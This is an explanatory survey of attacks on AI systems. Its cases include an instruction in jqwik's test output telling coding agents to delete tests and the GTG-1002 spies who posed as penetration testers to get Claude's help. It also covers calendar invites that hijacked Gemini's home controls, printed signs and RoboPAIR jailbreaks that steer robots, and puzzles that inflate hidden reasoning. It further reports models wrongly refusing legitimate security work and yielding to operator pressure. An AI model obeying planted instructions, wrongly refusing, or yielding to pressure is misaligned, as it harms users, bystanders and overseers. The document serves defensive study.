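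Link is right that he did not conceal the change from anyone who read the source code. The function's name even showed that the message was for coding agents. But warning people not to use agents is different from warning them that the library will instruct agents to delete work, and according to Nesbitt, the user guide did not describe the message until after the complaint. Nesbitt also points out that few projects take time to review a small update to a testing tool.

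Link had authority over jqwik but not over the agents on other people's computers. His defenders can fairly say that he owes his users nothing and that an agent shouldn't obey a sentence in a test log anyway. But he could have stated his terms without asking for anyone's work to be deleted, and he soon did. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* reports that version 1.10.1 only forbids agents to use the library. By the standard of authority, disclosure and harm, the deletion instruction was tampering, while the ban is an ordinary condition of use.

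It is unclear whether anyone lost work. The Executive Brief says that agents deleted tests. Nesbitt, who followed the dispute closely in its first days, describes a user who found the sentence and removed jqwik from his project, but doesn't mention any deletions. Newer agents may well ignore such a crude instruction, though a less conspicuous one could be more effective.

Scanners for malicious packages would have found nothing suspicious in jqwik, because they look for things like network connections, changes to files and disguised code, and jqwik only printed a line of plain English. A signed record of the kind Cline adopted wouldn't have raised an alarm either, because the rightful maintainer made the change and released it normally. Nesbitt adds that error messages, package descriptions and comments in source code reach agents by similar routes, so filtering test output alone would leave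 most of the problem.

### Cursor: an altered extension around an unaltered model

On 29 October 2026, developers who used the code editor Cursor could download a copy of Anthropic's official extension for Claude Code, its coding agent, that someone had altered to open a backdoor, here in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. The copy appeared to be the official extension. Nobody had changed the model or its instructions. As far as anyone has reported, Claude would have kept answering normally, so testing its answers would not have revealed the tampering.

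Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes the security firm Phorion's findings about the added code, which ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code tried to give the attacker remote login access and installed further scripts that would survive a restart. It also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. It did not send the values of those settings, but the attacker could use the names to judge which machines were worth targeting again.

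Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the altered copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. until 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. According to Cursor, the remote login would have failed on most machines because one step required administrator rights. Phorion also found a mistake in the code that often stopped that step on Macs. These obstacles protected many victims, but they didn't stop the scripts from installing themselves or the details from reaching the attacker.

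Cursor withdrew the extension, closed its marketplace, changed its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It also had the attacker's server taken offline. Developers still had work to do, because removing the extension left the added scripts behind. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Cursor advised them to disconnect affected machines and replace every credential stored there. For a developer with access to several companies' systems, this work could easily take more time than the assistant had saved.

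At first it was unclear how the altered copy got into the marketplace. Phorion said it had found the extension on Open VSX, a separate marketplace that supplies several editors, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was involved. Cursor's later investigation supports Sharma. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attacker began with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, an outside company, and eventually obtained another credential from Cursor's internal data. The attacker used that credential to put the altered copies directly into the cache from which Cursor served extensions.

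Cursor's cache delivered finished software to users and Cline's held parts for building it, but both companies trusted whatever their cache contained. If Anthropic had signed the extension and Cursor's editor had refused any copy whose signature didn't match, an intruder with access only to the cache could not have passed off an altered copy to users. Users could not have detected an altered copy by checking the publisher's name, because the listing was genuine.

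Sharma recommends watching what an extension does, since a coding tool that plants login keys should stand out within seconds. This would work well in the Cursor case. It would be less reliable against the altered Cline, which installed a legitimate package in a legitimate way, and it would have missed jqwik's sentence. The first suspicious act in the jqwik case would have been the agent deleting the tests, which a monitor could easily mistake for something the developer had asked for.

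## The GTG-1002 campaign, 2025: users who deceived the model about their purpose

The Cursor intruder had to steal credentials and alter software. A user can manipulate a model with much less effort by lying about the reason for a request. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group of spies had done this with Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Those organisations could neither see nor control what the group told Claude.

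### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some press coverage confused the two numbers. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations.

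The group had built a program that took a target from a human operator, divided the attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The story was plausible because companies do pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. Each job also looked ordinary on its own, and Claude never received the whole plan.

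Much of this jailbreak depended on a lie. If what the users said had been true, many of the same requests would have been proper.

The lie worked long enough for the campaign to start. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

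### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates, from the number, speed and pattern of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work without help. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness in a target's systems and prepare a way in, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic had first written in that summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to say that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

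The percentage covers only the attacks themselves, not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the program around Claude and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. That is a large saving in labor for an attacker, but a more modest claim than Anthropic's description of an attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

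People also had to check Claude's work because it made things up and often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. These were hallucinations, the same kind of error that honest users get. CyberScoop counts at least four points in the attack where a person had to check Claude's output or send Claude back to work.

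The attackers had turned Claude to their own purpose but still couldn't rely on it, because a model that accepts a task may do it badly. How much this slowed them is unclear. A false password wastes little of an attacker's time, since trying it exposes the mistake, but someone has to read a supposedly secret document to find out that it isn't secret. Anthropic regards these fabrications as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Later models may fabricate less, so potential targets would be unwise to count on this obstacle.

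### What outsiders could check

Reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report had none and that the techniques it described were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A specialist who goes by djnn, quoted in The Stack, made a similar complaint, saying that the main purpose of such a report is to help others discover the attack.

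Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but thought it had left out too much. Readers could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had stepped in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. That partly answers Beaumont, because at least some defenders could act on them. It doesn't answer Easterly, because the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and the account of what the operators told Claude both rest on usage records that Anthropic holds.

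The evidence for blaming China was also only partly public. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. They could have faked this schedule, but Klein said he had other evidence that he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. They may just have thought Claude was the best tool for the job.

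Later evidence makes it more credible that attackers can work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns and gives indicators for several of them, so other companies can check parts of its account. It claims that the method has spread from state-sponsored spies to criminals and lone activists. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied prompt logs that attackers had left behind, so its evidence doesn't depend on an AI developer's word. It found that novices had limited success, while advanced users got models to produce sophisticated attack tools. None of this confirms who was behind GTG-1002 or how much of the work Claude did.

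### Whether anyone deceived the model in the 2026 cases

To establish that an attacker deceived a model, an investigator needs to know what the attacker told it and that this was false. The use of AI in an attack isn't enough evidence, because the attacker may have chosen a model with few restrictions or asked only for things that the model would do for anyone.

Anthropic's accounts of the 2026 cyberattacks describe in some detail what the attackers did with Claude, but mostly omit what they told it about their purpose. Its September report links one operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operators used AI agents to alter their malicious software whenever a security product recognised it. Another group, which included two undergraduates and was apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. A French-speaking activist got into at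 least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. Any of these attackers may have deceived Claude about their purpose, but Anthropic's accounts don't establish that they did.

The same report has better evidence on two propaganda operations. Anthropic traced one account to an Istanbul technology company that was selling a system for manipulating Malaysian elections with about a thousand fake social media accounts. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept building the system. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude help score the staff of a radio station. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept it. Both users disguised their purpose after Claude had objected to it.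 This is close to what GTG-1002 did, though neither user needed a false identity.

Many of the attacks in the autumn of 2026 involved ARTEX, a free program that connects to a model the user chooses and carries out penetration tests with little human help. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had used it since at least August, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer, who said he had meant ARTEX for authorised tests, withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

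Attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. One attraction, according to an FBI alert, was their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". That framing is a lie whenever the target hasn't agreed to a test. The lie may not have made a difference, because a model with so few safeguards might have helped without it. The alert also doesn't include what attackers told the models in particular attacks.

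Two European cases leave even more questions unanswered. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission noticed the attack on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other staff services for more than ten days. Politico identified the AI tool as ARTEX, but the Commission did not name it.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity confirmed on 26 November that attackers had used AI agents in five attacks within a few days. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* reports that four succeeded and that three operators of critical infrastructure were among the targets. The office had first said that every such attack it knew of had succeeded, according to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*. It mentioned ARTEX as an example of the kind of tool involved. No one has published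 evidence that the attackers deceived a model in either the Commission's case or the Swiss ones.

### Why the model can't tell

A penetration tester and an attacker may ask for the same scan of the same network. Only the tester has the network owner's permission, and the model can't contact the owner to confirm it. A user could paste in a signed contract, but someone who lies about his job can also forge a contract. Splitting the work into small tasks makes the two harder to tell apart, because even a truthful tester's request to try a list of passwords can look suspicious or harmless, depending on what the model assumes about the rest of the work.

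If a developer makes the model more suspicious, honest users get more refusals. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports a comparison of AI agents and human testers on a real organisation's network. Claude Code immediately refused the researchers' legitimate test, even though it worked for the GTG-1002 spies who falsely claimed to be doing one. A different agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 did not refuse, which suggests that the outcome depended partly on how the software around the model presented the task.

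A refusal can be especially harmful during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face's staff gave data from the attack to the leading AI models and asked for help reconstructing what had happened. The models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The data would have looked malicious because it recorded an attack.

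These examples show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often. Even a low rate could turn away more honest users than attackers, because honest users probably far outnumber attackers. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with a network scan, and 100 of them are attackers. If the model refuses 90% of the attackers and 5% of the others, it turns away 90 attackers and 495 honest users. Some of those attackers will then reword the request, as the operators of the Malaysian system did, or go to another model.

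### What honest users pay

A developer can avoid judging each user's story by withholding dangerous abilities from almost everyone. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Users gain less by lying under this approach, but a hospital security engineer outside the programme also loses the model's help. He could use a less restricted model, as an attacker would, but his employer may not allow him to give it confidential data.

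Anthropic has some evidence in favour of such restrictions. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks, and all the attacks it described used its other models. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have chosen models that were easier to use, in which case the restrictions moved the attacks elsewhere without preventing them.

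Identity checks would let a developer give known security professionals more freedom, but a person's real name and occupation don't reveal what he will do next. One of the Changsha group had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. An extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed that two of his victims had paid him $2,000 and $5,000 through programs meant to reward people who report security flaws honestly. Both might have passed a check on their professional background.

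Attackers can also use someone else's identity. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and many leave their keys where strangers can find them. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. An attacker affiliated with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the developer, these requests appear to come from the key's owner, who pays for them and may come under suspicion.

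Checks on faces and documents have weaknesses too. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites Amazon's finding that attackers used live deepfakes (fake video of a person) to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. If AI developers added similar checks, honest users would have to hand over their documents, and the best-equipped criminals might still get in.

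Developers also suspend accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002's. Unlike a refusal, a ban stops a user from trying again on the same account, but a mistaken ban can cut a company off from software it depends on. A ban may do less to a determined attacker, who can switch accounts. The operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

### Kriminal.ai and jailbreaking as a service

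Someone who doesn't know how to jailbreak a model can pay for access to one that is already jailbroken. SC Media earlier reported on jailbroken models sold on criminal forums for up to $5,000 under names such as WormGPT. It also quoted an expert who saw a rise in "jailbreak-as-a-service". By August 2026, a subscription to the website Kriminal.ai started at $12.99 a month. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the site was on the open web, where Google listed it.

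ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal, a site that advertised its own unrestricted model, mostly rented other companies' models. The code the site sent to visitors' browsers listed xAI's Grok as the main model and others, including Claude, for particular tasks. Kriminal added standard instructions to each customer's request, telling the model to ignore its limits, and sold the answer for about ten cents. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when ThreatDown's researchers asked, though they rightly gave this less weight than the code.

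How well the jailbreak worked is harder to establish, because the claim that Kriminal answered 99% of questions comes from its own advertising. The site also claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of only eight per user. It is therefore better evidence that people are selling jailbroken access cheaply than that many criminals depend on it.

Buyers in this market can't rely on what they get either. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude. Customers' requests went to a different model, and the group's software stole their Anthropic login details for resale. Some customers may have been ordinary people looking for a bargain.

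Kriminal shows a limit of safeguards that judge one conversation at a time. Each of its suppliers can close an account, but none can see the whole business. xAI could refuse a request from Kriminal's account, but it would not know which customer had sent the request or what that customer had asked another company's model. ThreatDown points out that other suppliers know even less. The payment company handles a cryptocurrency payment without learning what it buys, and the hosting company carries traffic without knowing its purpose.

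A developer can learn more by looking across conversations. Once someone has identified a block of instructions that appears in thousands of requests, it should be easy to search for, although Kriminal could reword it or open new accounts. GTG-1002's sustained activity aroused suspicion, and Anthropic has since been working on systems to detect autonomous attacks early. Such monitoring also has a downside for honest users, because the developer must analyse their conversations together and perhaps keep them for longer.

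Reselling Grok breaks xAI's terms of use, but SiliconANGLE reports that neither company has said publicly whether it acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. Even if the site closed, its customers could turn to models that no developer can monitor. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted 6,644 openly available models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and people had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. People who run these models on their own computers don't need an account that a developer could close, or a false story to get the model to help.

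Targets can protect themselves with ordinary security measures. Anthropic found that none of the attacks in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and the Swiss office says AI agents exploit guessable passwords and known flaws. The office advises organisations to require a second proof of identity at login and to install, within 24 hours, critical updates on internet-facing systems. The short deadline makes more work for technical staff, but it helps against attackers regardless of which model they use or what they have told it.

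## Gemini and the smart home, 2025: manipulation that moves physical devices

Attackers in the earlier cases damaged data, software and people's reputations. Someone who misleads an assistant connected to a heater or a robot can also cause physical effects. In 2025, three researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to operate the lights, shutters and boiler in a flat.

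### From the calendar to the boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe the attack, which they tried only on their own accounts and devices. OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* reports that the demonstration took place in a new flat in Tel Aviv. The lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on.

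The planted instructions were in the invitation's title. Nothing happened until the occupant asked Gemini about his upcoming events, which brought the title into the conversation. When he thanked the assistant, it operated the device. The attacker needed the occupant's email address and an invitation that reached his calendar. Google Calendar has a setting that can restrict invitations from strangers, but it would not stop a former partner or a colleague.

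The attack doesn't work every time. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses a version that streamed video of the victim, notes that it works only if the user asks about the calendar, and may fail even then. Nassi and colleagues don't report how many attempts they needed.

Gemini divides its work among agents with different tools. One reads the calendar, another controls home devices, and a central model called the orchestrator decides which of them to start. Google had put two barriers between the agents. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working text private and passed on only its output. But the calendar agent's output was a list of events that included the planted title, so neither barrier stopped the attacker's words from reaching the orchestrator along with the user's. Because language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from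 data, the orchestrator could follow the attacker's words and start the home agent.

### How the researchers rated the risk

The paper's 14 scenarios also include deleting appointments, leaking email subjects and opening Zoom to show the victim on camera. For three of the 14 (phishing, false information in Gemini's memory, and a worm that spreads by email), the paper relies on argument or earlier work and doesn't describe a new test.

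To rate the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for cybersecurity in cars. They judged the possible financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, and took the worst of the four as the impact. For likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker, and took the average. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), some computing skill (2), no particular moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2):

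(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Any average of 2.4 or more counted as "very likely". A grid then combined likelihood and impact into a single rating. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rated high, very high or critical, although the paper gives 73%.

The researchers rated opening the windows critical, the top rating, because someone could photograph the occupant at home. They rated the safety risk, that a burglar could climb in, one level lower. They rated control of the lights and the boiler high. If the occupant was away, the boiler might run for hours or days before they noticed.

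"Very likely" here means that the attack is easy, not that many people are expected to try it. The ratings are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they don't measure how much danger a Gemini user is in.

The researchers also estimated the risk with five proposed defences in place, such as checks on what agents pass to one another. They assumed that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful computers, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the average to 7/6, or about 1.17, and the windows to medium risk. But the boundary for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any factor would move the attack into the next category and return the windows to high risk. Nobody had tested whether the defences would make attacks that hard.

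### Google's repairs

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and install fixes. They presented the work in August at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Android Authority. Google's statement in the paper lists broader use of confirmation requests, better detection of suspicious links and a classifier to filter out planted instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations, and that its defences held. Google did the testing itself, and its statement gives no figures.

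Confirmation is the most important of these repairs for physical devices because it can stop an action after the model has been fooled. But it takes time, and people who have to approve every change to their lights may soon approve requests without reading them. Nassi and colleagues suggest asking for approval when an action involves data from outside. The assistant could then turn off the lights immediately when asked directly, but would need the user to tap to approve the same action if it had just read an invitation.

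They also propose a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action and a way to reverse it. Reversing the action works well if a boiler has been switched on, but it helps less if a window has been opened and a burglar has already come in.

### Signs that steer drones and vehicles

An attacker doesn't need to send anything to a machine that reads its surroundings. Some experimental drones and vehicles decide what to do next using vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed or digitally added signs to mislead such models.

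They tried three tasks on images, mostly from simulators and recorded drives. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on the safer of two roofs, and the attacker put a sign on the dangerous one. In the second, a car was waiting while pedestrians crossed, and the attacker used a sign to tell it to move. In the third, the system had to find a police car, and the attacker put a misleading label on an ordinary car.

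The researchers then printed signs and put them either on or beside a vehicle directly in front of a small robotic car. The table shows how often two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, gave the answer the attacker wanted. The figures for the first three tasks come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
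|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter because a model can choose the dangerous action by itself. InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, and adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much safer when there was no sign, but signs redirected it much more easily, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading.

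In one test with the small car, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as its reason for proceeding. The physical success rates appear to be based on the model's commands in response to photographs taken from the car, not on actual collisions. In a separate flight simulation, where the drone kept moving and taking new images, it always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

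A casual prankster would probably do worse than the researchers, who could query the model beforehand and knew its operator's instructions. They used this access and knowledge to choose the words and colours of their signs. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours fooled GPT-4o only 25.5% of the time, compared with about 73% when the researchers chose the colours too. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so a bystander might not understand them.

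Ignoring all writing would prevent these attacks but make the machine less safe in other ways. A car, for example, has to obey the signs that road workers hold up. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm, also run by GPT-4o, that ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint when asked to box a toy. In another test, irrelevant words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request.

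Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested three defences on a robot that sorts objects. Covering all text before the model saw the image was 100% effective. A second stage that verified the decision was 85 to 100% effective, and a warning in the prompt was 75 to 100% effective, depending on the model. Covering text may suit a robot that sorts by colour or shape, but it would stop a robot that has to read medicine labels from doing its job.

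### RoboPAIR and later tests of robots

Users can also misdirect a robot by talking to it. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, which automatically finds jailbreaks for robots, in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). They tested it on three systems, making five attempts at each of seven harmful tasks. All 35 attempts succeeded on every system, whereas direct requests had succeeded in only five, one and three attempts.

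The three perfect scores represent different levels of physical danger. Nvidia's Dolphins, a driving model, only wrote plans in response to video clips. GPT-4o planned the actions of the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath, but couldn't alter the ordinary software that handled the robot's sensors and movement. The Go2, a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree sells to the public, carried out the requests. Robey and colleagues also got the Go2's model to switch off obstacle avoidance, after which the dog would walk into whatever was in its way.

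Some of the harm in these tests was staged. For example, the Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking a metre and sitting down. The researchers point out that walking forward is harmful only in certain situations, which makes refusal harder to train in a robot than in a chatbot.

Attackers may not need a jailbreak to make a robot do something dangerous. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. The models refused 73% of the requests when users asked for written instructions, but only 18 to 25% when the models controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the real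 robot.

The models often misidentified objects, which explains part of this. But the refusal rate was no better when the researchers told the models what was on the table. In the 174 real trials where a model went ahead with the can and the burner, its output never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models mention these dangers in text. The study used a single wording for each task, so the exact percentages may not apply to other requests.

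*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap, but only in some models. Its eleven tasks paired a harmless request with a danger in the scene, such as putting a flask of Salmonella in a fridge meant for reagents. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm. All the increase came from the three openly available models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10%.

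The studies reached different results for the leading closed models, even though both tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They used different dangers, wordings and controls, and neither establishes which of these caused the different results. But both show that a good refusal rate in chat is not enough evidence to trust a model with a robot.

Alt's tests also included mild pressure from the operator. If a model declined, the operator reassured it, claimed responsibility, and then repeated the request. None of this gave the model new information about the danger, yet models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. An impatient employee could talk a robot out of a correct refusal without intending any harm.

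Healthcare robots may have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a simulation in which 72 models received 270 harmful instructions and violated the safety rules 54.4% of the time on average.

### Breaking into the robot instead

An intruder can take over a robot without misleading its model. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of several Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025) reports that the flaw affected the Go2, another four-legged robot and two humanoids. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could then infect others nearby.

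This was an ordinary programming mistake. According to the advisory *CVE-2025-35027*, the set-up software used text from the connection in a command without checking it first. The mistake resembles SQL injection, and programmers know how to prevent it. NVD's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025) records a related fault, a secret key written into the software itself. The *CVE-2025-35027* advisory lists a proof of concept but no attacks on real owners, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* rates the severity 7.3 out of 10. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says any real spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

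The Go2 was open to two attacks that need different repairs. A jailbreak works through the functions that Unitree gave the language model, so better refusals or fewer functions would help. The Bluetooth attack bypasses the model, and only a software repair would stop it, but that repair would not prevent a jailbreak.

Particle News' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*, a summary of other coverage, says Unitree acknowledged the problem on 29 September and claimed to have finished most of the fixes. PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* quotes Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, who accused Unitree of ignoring earlier reports.

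### Limits outside the model

The danger a misled model poses depends on what it controls and which protections it can't remove. Both vary considerably, even among the few systems described here.

| System | What the model controls | Protection outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with Google Home, a product | Lights, shutters, boiler | Since Google's repairs, user approval for risky actions |
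| Unitree Go2, a product | Walking, posture, camera | Obstacle avoidance, but the model could switch it off |
| Jackal with GPT-4o, a research system | Plans and destinations | Sensors and control software that the model can't change |
| Alt's simulated arm, a research system | Which objects to move, pour or put down | Separate software that plans movements around obstacles |

Language models already operate devices and command motion in products such as Gemini and the Go2. The driving results are further from everyday use because Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, though they chose widely available models that they say several commercial controllers can run. A car that used a vision-language model only to describe the scene, and other software to decide when to brake, would face a smaller risk than the small car they tested.

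Limits on speed, force and distance are valuable because they can hold even if the model has been completely fooled. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) mentions one method, the control barrier function, which other researchers have used to stop a robot from colliding with objects. In a simple version, the robot may approach a person no faster than

*v* = γ(*d* − *d*₀)

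where *d* is the distance to the person, *d*₀ is the smallest gap allowed and γ sets how quickly the robot must slow down. If γ is 1 per second and the smallest gap is half a metre, the robot can approach at 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. It has to stop at half a metre, whatever the model asks for. This works only if the sensors measure the distance correctly, the robot can brake in time and the model can't turn the limit off. An intruder with complete control of the robot's software might turn it off, so the safest limits are in separate hardware.

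Such limits don't help when the danger lies in what the robot is handling. Alt's arm had collision-avoidance software but still put dangerous things in the wrong places. A robot can pour bleach into ammonia slowly, and a drone can land softly on the wrong roof. Another safeguard, RoboGuard, addresses this by using a language model to turn general safety rules into precise conditions for the current scene. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against them. This check can catch a plan to enter a forbidden area, but the conditions may be wrong if the language model misinterprets the scene.

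Home devices need limits suited to what they do. A boiler's thermostat caps the temperature no matter who switched the boiler on. But limiting how fast a window opens doesn't keep a burglar out, so the owner's best protection is to require approval before the assistant opens a window, or to leave the windows disconnected from it.

None of these studies and news reports describes an injury or accident traced to someone misleading a model. The researchers worked with their own devices, in laboratories or in simulation. Real cases could be hard to recognise because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, an attacker could show the sign on a removable display and delete the message afterwards. Investigators could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary error of judgement unless the vehicle had saved its camera images and the model's answers.

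## OverThink, 2025: attacks that waste a system's time and money

A manipulated system can also harm the people who run it while doing its job correctly. In 2025, researchers put an irrelevant puzzle into the text a model consulted to answer a question. The model worked on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, which was sometimes 46 times as long as usual, and then answered the question normally. The operator pays for the extra work, and other users may have to wait for it to finish.

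### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that two inputs of the same length can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy. One reason is that language models split text into tokens, and every extra token means more computation. A typical English vocabulary splits the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but a single typing mistake raises that to seven.

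The researchers searched for inputs that required the most computation, which they called sponge examples because they soak up energy. These often increased language models' response time and energy use by a factor of 30, though the effect on image models was smaller. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. An outsider could find such inputs by timing the service's responses. But the attacker had to submit them himself, and nobody was relying on the translation.

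An attacker can also make a model wasteful during training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) controlled a few of the training updates and made the model use more energy on every input. They found that cleaning such a model may cost more than most users can afford.

### A puzzle in the reference material

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide these steps from users but charge for the tokens they use. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) used indirect prompt injection to make this hidden reasoning longer.

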